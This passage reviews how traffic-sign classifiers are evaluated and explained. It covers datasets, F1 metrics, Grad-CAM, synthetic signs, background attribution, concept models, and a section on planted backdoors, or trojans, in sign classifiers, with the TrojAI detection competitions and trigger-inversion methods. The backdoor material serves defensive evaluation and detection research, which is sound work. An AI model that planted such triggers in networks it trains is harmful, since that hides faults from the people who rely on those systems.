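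Models also struggle with small signs, a weakness that a high minimum sign size would hide. The best Mapillary detector had an average precision of 74 for signs smaller than 32 × 32 pixels and 92 for medium-sized ones. When Ertler and colleagues shrank the images so that the longer side had at most 2,048 pixels, the score fell to 57 for small signs but only to 89 for medium ones.

File format may also matter for small signs. ZOD provides its frames as JPG files and as larger, lossless PNG files. Alibeigi and colleagues recommend the JPG files because compression made little difference to the models they tested, but those models located vehicles, other road users and pedestrians, not signs. JPG compression works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so a sign 11 pixels wide may span only a few blocks. Training on both formats would be worthwhile before relying on the smallest crops.

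Researchers also have to decide how to handle partly hidden signs. Ngo and colleagues dropped them, which avoids counting it as an error when a classifier misses a symbol that nobody could see. A robustness study could instead train on fully visible signs and test on partly hidden ones, using ZOD's occlusion labels to measure how quickly accuracy falls as occlusion increases.

Leaving out rare classes, as Ngo and colleagues did, makes the scores more reliable but the task less realistic. Merging rare classes into broader groups, such as all warning signs, keeps the images but loses the distinctions between symbols that explanations are supposed to capture.

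### Frames that are close together

The researchers selected ZOD's frames individually, but their own measure of geographical coverage suggests that splitting the frames at random is still unsafe. They found that the total area within 75 m of at least one annotated frame was 705 km².

Without any overlap, 100,000 circles with a 75 m radius would cover 1,767 km². At most 40% of the frames can therefore have a circle that overlaps no other, so at least 60% have another frame within 150 m. Frames this close together may face opposite directions or show different signs, but some pairs probably show the same sign. A random split could therefore put images of the same sign in both the training and test sets, as with GTSRB.

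To avoid this, a researcher can use ZOD's metadata to group all frames taken within a few hundred metres of each other and keep each group in one set. Holding out whole countries would be stricter, but it would also test the classifier on unfamiliar sign designs.

### A baseline with two F1 scores

Alibeigi and colleagues trained a baseline classifier on ZOD's signs using ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers. They left out classes with fewer than ten signs in the validation set. The classifier had a micro F1 score of 95.4% but a macro F1 score of 78.5%.

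Both scores start from three counts for each class. True positives (TP) are signs of the class that the classifier labels correctly, false positives (FP) are other signs that it wrongly assigns to the class, and false negatives (FN) are signs of the class that it misses. The F1 score of the class is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all classes, so a class with ten signs counts as much as one with 10,000. Micro F1 is the same formula applied once to the three counts summed over all classes. Each error is a false negative for the correct class and a false positive for the predicted class. With *T* correct answers and *E* errors, micro F1 is therefore 2*T* / (2*T* + *E* + *E*) = *T* / (*T* + *E*), which is the accuracy.

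Suppose a test set has 990 pedestrian-crossing signs and 10 polar-bear warning signs. A classifier labels all the crossing signs correctly but mislabels eight of the polar-bear signs as crossing signs.

| | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 990 | 8 | 0 | 99.6% |
| Polar bears | 2 | 0 | 8 | 33.3% |
| Micro F1 (counts added up) | 992 | 8 | 8 | 99.2% |
| Macro F1 (average of the classes) | | | | 66.5% |

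The classifier misses most polar-bear warnings, which barely lowers its micro score. The misses lower its macro score more, but that score, like the class average for GTSRB, is sensitive to a few rare signs.

ZOD's results have the same pattern. The network's average accuracy was 93.4% on the ten most common classes and 65.4% on the ten rarest classes included. The 93.4% is lower than the micro F1 of 95.4%, possibly because the average weights the ten classes equally. The few most common signs could have higher accuracy than the others, and they would contribute far more to the micro score.

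The accuracy on rare classes is uncertain. If each of the ten classes had only ten validation signs, the margin of error on their average would be about nine percentage points in either direction at 95% confidence. The 28-point gap is much larger than that, so it is probably real. The macro score is probably too favourable, because the classes the researchers left out had very few examples and the network may well have done worse on them.

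It's less clear why the rare classes are harder. The network had fewer training examples of them, but rare signs might also have more complicated symbols or appear in worse conditions. Researchers could separate these explanations by retraining the network with only a few examples of one common class and the usual number of the others. If accuracy on that class fell to about 65%, the lack of examples would probably be enough to explain the gap.

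The ZOD baseline has an error rate of 4.6%, about six times the 0.73% that the small network from Brunner and colleagues gets on GTSRB. This ratio doesn't measure how much harder ZOD signs are than GTSRB signs, because the two tests differ in their classes, image sizes and lighting, and Alibeigi and colleagues were not trying to get the highest possible score.

### Labelling faults and missing labels

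Incorrect labels matter more as classifiers get better. If 1% of test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores about 99%, and all its apparent errors are annotators' mistakes. A researcher who tries to explain those errors would be looking for a fault the network doesn't have.

Ertler and colleagues report annotation errors in the Mapillary dataset in unusual detail. A second annotator checked 5,000 images with 26,000 signs and found that 0.5% of the boxes needed correction. The first annotators had missed 0.89% of the signs, mostly very small ones, and 2.45% of their boxes did not contain a sign. Another annotator could remove these false boxes in a later step.

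These figures describe only the boxes. Annotators chose each sign's class by picking a matching template from a list of thousands, which a neural network had sorted by similarity to the sign. The sorting made the task manageable, but it may have encouraged annotators to accept a plausible template near the top. Ertler and colleagues give no error rate for this step.

Ngo and colleagues found another kind of fault when they described the Mapillary signs by attributes. They generated 2,000 attribute entries from the label names, then compared them with images and had to correct 728 (36%). The label names were often a poor guide to what the signs looked like, even if every image was labelled correctly. Anyone who trains a classifier on attributes should therefore check the attribute table against images.

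The problem extends beyond signs. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) reviewed 78 traffic-scene datasets in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* and found that inconsistent or insufficient annotations were a recurring limitation.

Alibeigi and colleagues say that skilled annotators made all of ZOD's labels by hand and that the labels then went through quality checks, but they don't report an error rate for signs. Zenseact's *Dataset Card for ZOD* has headings for the annotation process and for bias, risks and limitations, but no details under either.

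The paper does acknowledge several limitations:

- Some frames have no sign annotations. This does little harm to a classifier, which just gets fewer crops, but a detector trained on those frames could learn to treat real signs as background.
- The annotations don't follow objects consistently over time, so researchers can't use them to study how a system combines several views of one sign.
- The quality of the 3D boxes declines at long distances, and annotators miss more objects there. The 2D boxes, which researchers would use for crops, extend much further.
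- The researchers tested the effect of anonymisation only on 2D object detection. They had blurred faces and licence plates or replaced them with synthetic ones, and found no significant loss in performance. The test did not include signs.

### Few studies use the crops

No published studies seem to train classifiers on ZOD's sign crops, apart from the baseline by the dataset's makers, so there seem to be no interpretability studies of such classifiers. The closest study is probably by Ngo and colleagues, who use Mapillary crops to study classifiers that predict a sign's attributes separately.

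New work still uses the older datasets. For example, in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data*, Yuca, Internò and colleagues (2026) studied how cars could train a sign classifier together without sharing their images. They used GTSRB and a Belgian dataset, though they note that sign datasets are often specific to one country. They excluded the task of finding distant signs in bad weather.

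Convenience probably explains much of the preference for GTSRB, which provides finished crops, an official test set and many earlier results for comparison. Two teams using ZOD could choose different minimum sizes, classes and splits, making their scores incomparable. A published list of crops with a fixed split by location would mostly solve this problem.

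## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

The labels in GTSRB and ZOD give the correct class of each sign, so researchers can check a classifier's answers, but they have no comparable way to check an explanation. Papers on new sign classifiers often include a few attribution maps, usually brightest on the sign, as evidence that the classifier works for the right reasons.

On a real photograph, however, nobody knows what the network used to classify the sign. If the saliency map for a 60 speed limit sign is bright over the whole disc, the network may have used the digit 6, or it may have used only the red ring and predicted 60 because that limit was common in the training images.

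Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the right explanation in advance. They either generate the images themselves, so that they control which features predict the class, or plant a fault in a network and check whether an interpretability method finds it. For very small networks, they can also prove that one part of the network, called a circuit, is enough to produce a given behaviour.

### How Grad-CAM computes its map

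Many of the maps in sign research come from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017. It was designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. *Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM* (2026) gives the formulas, which amount to five steps:

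1. Run the image through the network. Record the score *y*ᶜ of the class *c* and the feature maps *A*ᵏ of a late layer. *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (2025) specifies the score before softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities.
2. For every cell (*i*, *j*) of every feature map, calculate the gradient ∂*y*ᶜ/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ. This is how fast the class score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
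3. Average the gradients over the *Z* cells of each feature map to get one weight per map: αₖᶜ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*ᶜ/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Add up the feature maps, multiplied by their weights, and set negative results to zero: *L*ᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ*A*ᵏ).
5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image as a heat map.

For example, suppose one filter responds to curved strokes and another to the rim of a disc. Their weights are 0.5 and 0.1. A cell on the digit 6, where the filters have values of 4 and 0, gets 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 2. A cell on the rim, where the values are 0 and 6, gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The digit is brighter on the map, even though the rim filter responds more strongly.

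These steps also limit what a map can show. In the empty middle of a give-way sign, a filter for symbols has a value of about zero and adds almost nothing to the map, so the middle stays dark even if the network's answer depends on the middle being empty.

Grad-CAM's low resolution is another limit. In a common setup, the image is 224 pixels wide and the last layer has 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. The margin around the sign in a GTSRB crop is only about 0.6 of a cell wide (own calculation), so Grad-CAM can't reliably separate the border of the sign from the strip of background next to it. *EXP-CAM* (2025) compares Grad-CAM with its own method on ordinary photographs and describes the Grad-CAM maps as broad, with some importance leaking onto the background. That comparison uses a few selected images and comes from the developers of a rival method, but blurry maps are to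 be expected with such a coarse grid.

The acne paper interprets its maps more cautiously than most, as an "indirect plausibility check". In this check, a map that highlights the affected skin is weak evidence that the classifier is sound, while a map that highlights the background is a warning even if the answer is correct. Treating such a map as a warning assumes that a sound classifier needs little information from the background, which can be tested with computer-generated signs.

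### Generating 105,500 German signs

Synset Signset Germany contains 500 images of each of 211 classes of German sign, including the 43 classes in GTSRB. Sielemann and colleagues generated each image in four stages:

1. **Template.** They took the design from Wikipedia's overview of German signs, faded its colours by random amounts and added grey dirt, including rectangles that imitate worn stickers.
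2. **Surface.** A generative network, which had learned from more than 200 worn signs, turned the template into a surface with realistic damage.
3. **Scene.** A simulator mounted the sign on a pole, sometimes with other signs, and chose a camera angle. It surrounded the sign with one of 327 panoramas, which supplied both the background and the light. Three-quarters of the scenes also contain a tree that may cast a shadow on the sign.
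4. **Camera.** The simulator added the defects of a real camera, such as wrong exposure, noise, lens flare and motion blur.

The generative network worked on small patches and had no information about which sign they came from. This largely removes any link between a class and its typical damage, so a classifier can't use stickers as a shortcut to the class. A classifier trained on GTSRB might do so, for instance with the low-standing "pass on the right" signs. The method also has gaps, such as not supporting grey as a sign colour and not simulating how real signs reflect headlights.

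Every image comes with a segmentation image, a mask that marks exactly which pixels belong to the sign, and the random parameter values that the simulator chose for the scene and camera effects. GTSRB gives only a rectangle around each sign. Researchers can use the mask to measure how much of an attribution map falls on the sign, and the scene parameters to change one condition at a time.

To test how realistic the images were, Sielemann and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-Small networks on different datasets and tested each network on all of them. They used the 43 classes that their dataset shares with GTSRB and included CATERED, an earlier synthetic dataset from a driving simulator.

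| Training images | Accuracy on Synset Signset | Accuracy on GTSRB | Accuracy on CATERED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synset Signset | 99.5% | 98.3% | 84.4% |
| GTSRB | 89.4% | 99.9% | 77.1% |
| CATERED | 50.0% | 76.4% | 86.1% |

A network trained only on synthetic signs classified 98.3% of the real ones correctly, 1.2 percentage points less than on new synthetic images. This is very good for synthetic data and far better than CATERED's 76.4%. But the network trained on GTSRB reached 99.9%, so training on synthetic images led to more than ten times as many errors on real signs.

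The reverse test is harder to interpret. The GTSRB network classified only 89.4% of the synthetic images correctly, which Sielemann and colleagues take as a sign that their images are more challenging. Some of the images could also be unlike anything a real camera would record, and the accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The researchers acknowledge that synthetic images must meet considerably higher standards as test data than as training data.

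They also used the simulator to study explanations, measuring what share of the positive importance lay on the sign as they increased the motion blur for a small network trained on GTSRB. The share fell from 0.74 without blur to 0.63 with medium blur and 0.58 with strong blur, while a measure of robustness fell from 0.90 to 0.88 and 0.84. They concluded that blur makes both the predictions and the explanations worse. However, blur smears the sign's edges into the surroundings. If the mask follows the sharp outline, some useful evidence ends up outside it, and the share would fall even for a perfect explanation.

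### Six datasets that differ in two ways

In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sound classifier ignores the background. They used the same simulator to produce six datasets, each with 82 classes and, per class, 500 training and 600 test images.

The datasets differ in how the background relates to the sign. In three of them, each sign appears in its most likely environment under German traffic rules. A wildlife warning stands in the countryside and a warning about children stands in a town, though some classes are likely in both. In the other three, the simulator picks the environment at random. The researchers used 70 urban and 70 rural panoramas, and removed scenes such as city parks from the urban set.

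The three datasets in each group differ in camera angle. The camera faces the sign directly in one and deviates by a random angle in the other two. The sideways deviation has a standard deviation of 13.3 degrees in the medium version and 26.6 degrees in the high version.

The researchers kept everything else as similar as they could, with a degree of control that would be impossible with real photographs. They chose 25 round, 25 triangular and 25 rectangular signs, plus seven with other shapes, and spread the shapes and colours across town and country as evenly as was possible with German signs. They also left out horizontal poles and additional signs, which might have drawn importance away from the main sign.

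They then trained three types of network on each dataset: ConvNeXt-Small, the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny, and the older ResNet-50. To measure how much each network depended on the sign, they calculated the pixel ratio:

pixel ratio = (sum of positive attributions on the sign) / (sum of positive attributions in the whole image)

A ratio of 0.80 means that 80% of the positive importance falls on the sign. (At one point the paper describes the denominator as a sum of absolute values, which would give lower ratios, but its illustration and detailed description use only the positive ones.)

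The attributions came from two very different methods, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP divided each image into 49 squares, replaced random combinations of them with a constant value, and recorded how the class score changed. After 1,000 such trials per image, it estimated each square's contribution to the score. This was so slow that the researchers used only 16,400 test images, all with a frontal camera and matching backgrounds.

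### The effect on importance and accuracy

Networks trained on matching backgrounds mostly gave the sign a smaller share of the importance than networks trained on random ones. The table shows the pixel ratio after training on random backgrounds minus the ratio after training on matching ones, in percentage points. A positive number means matching backgrounds shifted importance away from the sign.

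| Network | Attribution method | Frontal camera | Medium variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Kernel SHAP | +2.6 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Grad-CAM | −4.1 | +3.9 | +5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Kernel SHAP | +1.7 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Grad-CAM | +12.8 | +11.5 | +7.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Kernel SHAP | +1.1 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | +1.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 |

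The effect has the expected direction in 15 of 18 cases. Sielemann and colleagues consider it significant because the 95% confidence intervals are at most 0.7 points in either direction, but those intervals only cover variation between images. The researchers seem to have calculated the maps for one trained network per case, and a second training run on the same data might have given a somewhat different ratio. The general trend is believable, but I would not rely much on any single number, such as the −4.1.

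The choice of attribution method often mattered more than the background. For ConvNeXt-Tiny trained on random backgrounds and high camera variation, the sign's share of the attribution was 64% with Kernel SHAP and 84% with Grad-CAM. The two methods also give opposite results for which ConvNeXt network depends more on the background. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that this dependence grows with the number of parameters, and all their Grad-CAM results fit that conclusion. But with Kernel SHAP, the larger ConvNeXt had a higher pixel ratio than the smaller one on all six datasets, which suggests that it depends less on the background. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) also finds no simple relationship between model size and how well the maps locate the object.

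The effect on accuracy was tiny. These are the results for ConvNeXt-Small after 100 rounds of training, averaged over three training runs:

| Camera | Training backgrounds | Tested on random backgrounds | Tested on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Random | 99.83% | 99.88% |
| Frontal | Matching | 99.80% | 99.89% |
| High variation | Random | 99.38% | 99.34% |
| High variation | Matching | 99.30% | 99.35% |

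Across all three networks, training on matching backgrounds raised accuracy on test images with matching backgrounds by at most 0.04 percentage points, which works out to about 20 of 49,200 images. It lowered accuracy on test images with random backgrounds by at most 0.08 points, or about 40 images.

A permutation test, which checks how often random relabelling of the results would produce such a difference, gave *p* = 0.0001 for the gain. That probably overstates the evidence, because the 54 pairs include two results from each training run, one from the best round and one from the last, which are not independent. The gain is still probably real because it was so consistent.

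The background couldn't have raised accuracy much, because the signs alone were enough for over 99%. It might matter more when the sign is hard to read, and the researchers suggest adding rain, snow, fog and more occlusion to test this.

### Does importance on the background reveal a shortcut?

The ConvNeXt-Small network trained with random backgrounds and a frontal camera had nothing to gain from recognising the scene, yet Kernel SHAP placed 34% of the positive importance outside the sign. The share was 37% for the network trained with matching backgrounds. A researcher who had only one of these networks could not tell from its figure alone whether it used the scene.

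Some of that importance probably comes from legitimate use of edges. The outline of a triangular sign is visible only because the sign contrasts with the background, so a network that uses the shape has to use pixels on both sides of the edge. If Kernel SHAP replaces a square just outside the edge, it may disturb the outline and lower the score.

Sielemann and colleagues tested this by training networks on signs of a single shape. The outline is then the same for every class, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The pixel ratios of these networks were 2.7 to 8.0 points higher than those of networks trained on all shapes, with the largest increases for triangles. This is more than the effect of matching backgrounds under Kernel SHAP, and it supports the idea that networks use the background to recognise shapes. But the single-shape networks also had 25 classes to distinguish instead of 82,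 and less than a third as many training images. Training a network on 25 classes of mixed shapes would show how much of the increase comes from the shape.

A sign's size can also cause a low pixel ratio. If a map spread importance evenly over the image, the ratio would equal the share of the image that the sign covers. A rectangular sign fills its bounding box, a round sign fills about 79% of it, and a triangle fills half. ConvNeXt-Small's average ratios followed the same order, at about 0.73 for rectangular signs, 0.66 for round ones and 0.60 for triangles. Researchers should therefore compare ratios for the same test images, or subtract the ratio expected from an even map, before concluding that a network depends more on the background for some signs.

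The opposite mistake is also possible, because a shortcut can be on the sign itself. The panoramas also light the scene, and 13 of the 70 urban panoramas have artificial light, compared with one of the rural ones. The colour of the light on a sign could therefore indicate that the sign is in a town. A network that used this clue would have a high pixel ratio and appear sound.

Using the scene also isn't obviously wrong. Wildlife warnings are more common in the countryside, so a rural background could help a classifier recognize a sign half hidden by branches. Relying on the background could also cause errors if the sign stood at the edge of a town. Sielemann and colleagues say that whether background importance is desirable depends on what the system is for, and that researchers should investigate its causes rather than treat it as a defect.

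The most direct way to test whether the background affects a network's predictions is to change the background and see whether the predictions change. Tests on random backgrounds showed that the background did influence the networks, but lowered their accuracy by at most 0.08 points. The attribution maps alone could not have shown the size of this effect.

### Planted faults

Matching backgrounds had a weak and diffuse effect, so even a good explanation method might miss it. A planted fault gives a much clearer target. Someone trains a network to work normally unless a particular mark, called the trigger, appears in the image, and then to give a wrong answer. Researchers call this fault a backdoor or trojan. Majurski, Juba and colleagues, in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, give the example of a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign if the stop sign has a yellow square on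 it. Stickers on real signs can also fool an ordinary network, but a backdoor comes from tampering with the training, so the people who planted it know the correct explanation for the wrong answer.

The largest collection of such networks comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained the networks and ran a series of competitions. The early rounds used invented traffic signs placed on photographs of roads.

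The first round had 1,000 training networks, each of which distinguished five of these signs with more than 99% accuracy (NIST, *image-classification-jun2020*). Half of them had a planted fault, triggered by a polygon of a single colour on the sign. The second round had 1,104 networks (NIST, *image-classification-aug2020*). By the fourth round, in February 2021, the 1,008 training networks had also undergone adversarial training (NIST, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*). Adversarial training uses deliberately altered images to make a network less sensitive to small changes.

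Competing teams submitted programs to estimate the probability that an unfamiliar network had a fault. In the first round, a program could use the network itself and some normal example images, but not the network's training data. NIST varied the type of network, the size of the trigger and the proportion of training images that contained it, expecting these to affect the difficulty, but none of them clearly did.

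Even here, some labels were wrong. Because of a software bug, NIST had labelled four networks in the training set and two in the test set as faulty although they contained no trigger. A perfect program would therefore have appeared to misjudge two of the 100 test networks.

### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, an influential method from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the network alone. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that, for each class, the method searches for the smallest change that would make the network classify images of all other classes as that class. This change is normally large, but if someone has planted a trigger for one class, a small mark is enough, so that class stands out.

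To decide whether it stands out enough, the method compares the smallest change, *s*, with the median size over all classes:

anomaly index = |*s* − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the sizes from their median. The constant 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose the median change covers 100 pixels, the MAD is 20, and one class needs only 30 pixels. The index is then 70 / (1.4826 × 20) = 2.4, which is above the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse reports a fault.

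The 2022 paper says that a network with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a planted fault. This does not follow from the formula. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values are more than two standard deviations below the average. With 43 classes, as in GTSRB, and independent values, at least one value would fall that low in about 63% of sound networks (1 − 0.977^43). The real rate of false alarms is probably much lower, because sizes can't fall below zero and may bunch together at the low end, but measuring it requires tests on sound networks. The probability that a reported fault is real also depends on how common faults are.

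Neural Cleanse is also slow, since it repeats the search for every class. *NeuronInspect* (2019) instead checks attribution maps for unusual patterns. On a GTSRB network, it took 54 seconds, compared with 557 for Neural Cleanse. It also detected a fault that Neural Cleanse missed, with an index of 2.24 compared with 1.44. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the faster method, but it is a rare test of attribution maps against a known answer.

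The newer methods in TrojAI build on the same idea. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes K-Arm, which spends most of its time on the classes where the change is shrinking quickly or is already small. This reduced scanning time by 62–99% compared with methods that search every class.

Another program, Ex-Ray, deals with false alarms from natural triggers. For example, altering one digit can turn a 60 sign into an 80 sign, which is a real difference between the classes and no sign of tampering. Ex-Ray first finds the network's internal units that distinguish the two classes. If the reconstructed trigger acts mostly on the same units, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of another scanner by 17–41%.

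### How well the programs did

TrojAI scored the programs in two ways. The first is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(*p*) over all networks, where *p* is the probability that a program gave to the correct answer. Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that. The second is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty network is rated higher than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

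Reese and colleagues analysed the better programs in several rounds. In the fourth round, with 288 test networks trained on invented signs, only two teams had programs that met the study's quality threshold. One team's ten programs averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.902 and a cross-entropy of 0.326, and the other's four averaged 0.912 and 0.368. In a later image classification round, six teams had 96 programs above the threshold by September 2022, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.924.

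These averages leave out the weaker programs, so they reflect the performance of good methods rather than typical ones. They also aren't evidence of steady progress, because the networks changed between rounds and incompatible software prevented the researchers from running older programs on the 2022 networks.

Accuracy in the 2022 round also varied with the network. The programs were right about 76% of the time for networks with fewer than 15 classes and 87% for those with more. One team's programs reached 95% on ResNet-50 but 67% on MobileNet, a smaller network. An explanation method that passes a test on one kind of network therefore needs another test before researchers use it on a different kind.

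A program can score well on detection without explaining anything. Some teams used weight analysis, which looks for statistical irregularities in the network's parameters without running any images through it, and can detect a fault without finding the trigger or the affected class. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, comes closer to an explanation because it produces a candidate trigger that a person can compare with the real one. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially for larger networks, though it needs much more computation. To test interpretability, a competition would also have to score how closely the reconstructed trigger matches the planted one.

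The untampered half of the networks poses a harder problem, because NIST knew only that nobody had planted a fault in them, not that they had none. Reese and colleagues found that networks often develop "natural trojans" by learning shortcuts from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker could exploit these too. When a program flags an untampered network, the competition counts it as a mistake, even if the program has found a real weakness.

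## Classifiers that recognise shape, colour and symbol

Researchers who explain a network after training it still have to check whether the explanation is right. A concept model avoids part of this problem because it predicts named attributes of a sign, such as its shape, colour and symbol, and then determines the class from those attributes alone. The attributes therefore accurately account for the predicted class, but they don't explain how the model derived them from the pixels.

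### From the image to "speed limit 120"

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, built a concept model for GTSRB with two parts. The attribute recogniser is a neural network that outputs a probability for every possible value of four attributes:

- colour (3 values: blue, red and white)
- shape (4 values)
- symbol (26 values, including "deer", "text" and "undefined")
- text (10 values: eight numbers, "stop" and "undefined")

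The other part, a probabilistic circuit, is a network of sums and products that represents how often each combination of attributes occurs with each class. In the simplest version, the researchers take its rules directly from the training labels. The rule for a limit of 120 is:

colour = red AND shape = circle AND symbol = text AND text = 120 AND class = speed limit 120

Each rule has a weight, which is its share of the training images. The circuit uses these weights to calculate the probability of each class for a given combination of attributes. The model then combines the two parts:

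P(class | image) = Σ P(class | attributes) × P(colour | image) × P(shape | image) × P(symbol | image) × P(text | image)

The sum covers all 3 × 4 × 26 × 10 = 3,120 combinations. In the simple version, each GTSRB class has only one valid combination, so its score is the product of four probabilities. The following table shows this for a 120 sign, using invented probabilities and assuming that combinations matching no sign contribute nothing.

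| Case | Red | Circle | Symbol is text | Text is 120 | Score for 120 | Score for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Colour misread as white | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Number misread as 20 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

If the recogniser misreads the colour of a 120 km/h sign as white, the model still outputs 120, because GTSRB has no white sign with that number. But if it misreads the number as 20, the model outputs 20, because "red, circle, text, 20" also describes a real sign. A concept model can only correct a misread attribute if the other attributes rule out the wrong class.

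Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out one attribute at a time. Accuracy fell only slightly without colour or shape, but a lot without symbol or text.

### The same accuracy as an ordinary network

Chen and colleagues trained their model in three stages. They trained the recogniser on attribute labels, built the circuit, and then fine-tuned the recogniser to predict the class correctly while keeping the circuit fixed. They also tried a circuit that learns its structure from data, and compared both versions with other models. These are average accuracies over five training runs, on road signs and on AwA2, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal:

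| Model | GTSRB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural probabilistic circuit, rules from labels | 99.944% | 68.5% |
| Neural probabilistic circuit, learned structure | 99.888% | 87.3% |
| Ordinary network | 99.939% | 93.4% |
| Concept model with a simple linear second step | 99.810% | 82.3% |
| Concept model that learns logical rules (DCR) | 87.071% | 44.1% |

On GTSRB, the best concept model and the ordinary network differ in accuracy by 0.005 percentage points, or on average a fifth of an image in a test set of about 3,900. The concept model is as accurate as the ordinary network on this test, but there is no evidence that it is better.

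The test was also easier than the official one. The researchers split the 39,209 official training images 8:1:1, and they don't mention keeping the images of each sign together. If they split the images at random, images of the same sign would have ended up in both the training and test sets. This leakage would have helped both models and could hide a difference between them on new signs.

### Building and repairing a classifier in parts

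Heidemann and colleagues divide the work further by training a separate network, or module, for each attribute, with a yes-or-no output for features such as "red border" or "number 1". They aim to make safety engineering easier. Under ISO PAS 8800, a new standard for AI in road vehicles, developers are expected to find and fix weaknesses in repeated cycles, but retraining a whole network to fix one weakness may create another. The researchers propose working on three design choices separately.

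1. **Choose the attributes.** Developers can check the list before training anything. To keep a missed symbol from turning a warning sign into a give-way sign, Heidemann and colleagues replaced the attribute "triangular" with "triangle pointing up" and "triangle pointing down", so that give way differed from most warning signs in three attributes instead of one. To test the change, they introduced random errors into up to 5% of the correct attribute values and classified the result. The accuracy for give-way signs fell much less with the new list.
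2. **Choose how to combine them.** The most accurate method was also the simplest: pick the class whose attribute list is closest to the modules' outputs. It reached 97.66% on the official test set when it used the modules' confidence values, but 96.01% when it rounded them to yes or no. Rounding loses useful information. For example, if the modules for the digits 3 and 8 have confidences of 0.45 and 0.20, rounding removes both digits and leaves a tie between 30 and 80, while the original values favour 30.
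3. **Improve the weak modules.** The researchers retrained four modules with extra images from African, Arabic and Belgian sign collections. These collections have different classes from GTSRB, but a module only needs images labelled with its own attribute. For the exclamation mark, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on images with and without the attribute) rose from 91.05% to 95.52%.

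The third step raised the accuracy of the whole classifier from 97.66% to 97.83%. That is about 21 more images classified correctly, fewer than the 30 images of a single sign. The researchers picked the four modules partly for their low accuracy on the test set, so the gain might be smaller on new signs.

Results for individual modules can also depend on very few signs. The weakest module, for the arrow pointing down and left, had a balanced accuracy of 83.333%. Its symbol appears in 90 test images, which show only three different signs. A module with no false alarms would get exactly this score if it missed 30 of those images, so this module may have failed on just one sign.

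Even after the improvements, the classifier made about 270 errors, roughly three times as many as the small ordinary network of Brunner and colleagues. Heidemann and colleagues deliberately used a simple setup and did not optimise each module's design. Their results support the claim that developers can repair such a classifier one module at a time, but they do not show that it is already accurate enough to replace an ordinary one.

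### Earlier methods: semantic distance and logical rules

In 2019, Brunner and colleagues used attributes to check an existing classifier rather than to determine its output. They multiplied the activity in its last hidden layer by a matrix to get 49 attribute values. They calculated the matrix so that its transpose could approximately recover the activity from the attributes.

Rejecting impossible combinations, such as a crossed-out red no-overtaking sign, was the simplest way to use these values. For a finer measure, the researchers compared the predicted attributes *s* with the correct list *p* for the class that the classifier had chosen:

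*d* = 1 − (*s* · *p*) / (‖*s*‖ ‖*p*‖)

This semantic distance, *d*, is 0 when the two match perfectly. Each sign's list has 44 zeros and five ones, one for each group of attributes. If four groups match and the fifth clearly has the wrong value, *d* is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. If instead the colour is evenly split between red and blue, *d* is only about 0.05. The system rejects an answer when *d* exceeds a chosen threshold.

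Brunner and colleagues tested how well semantic distance separated correct answers from errors. It came a close second to Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the answers vary. They used 100 runs per image for Monte Carlo dropout, while semantic distance needs only one. The network's ordinary confidence score did well at first, but it gave some wrong answers the highest possible confidence, so no threshold could filter them out.

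The test involved only about 100 errors by one classifier, so small differences between the methods may not generalise. Semantic distance also has the same limitation as the worked example. If the classifier mistakes 120 for 20 and the attribute values also point to 20, the distance is close to zero and doesn't reveal the error.

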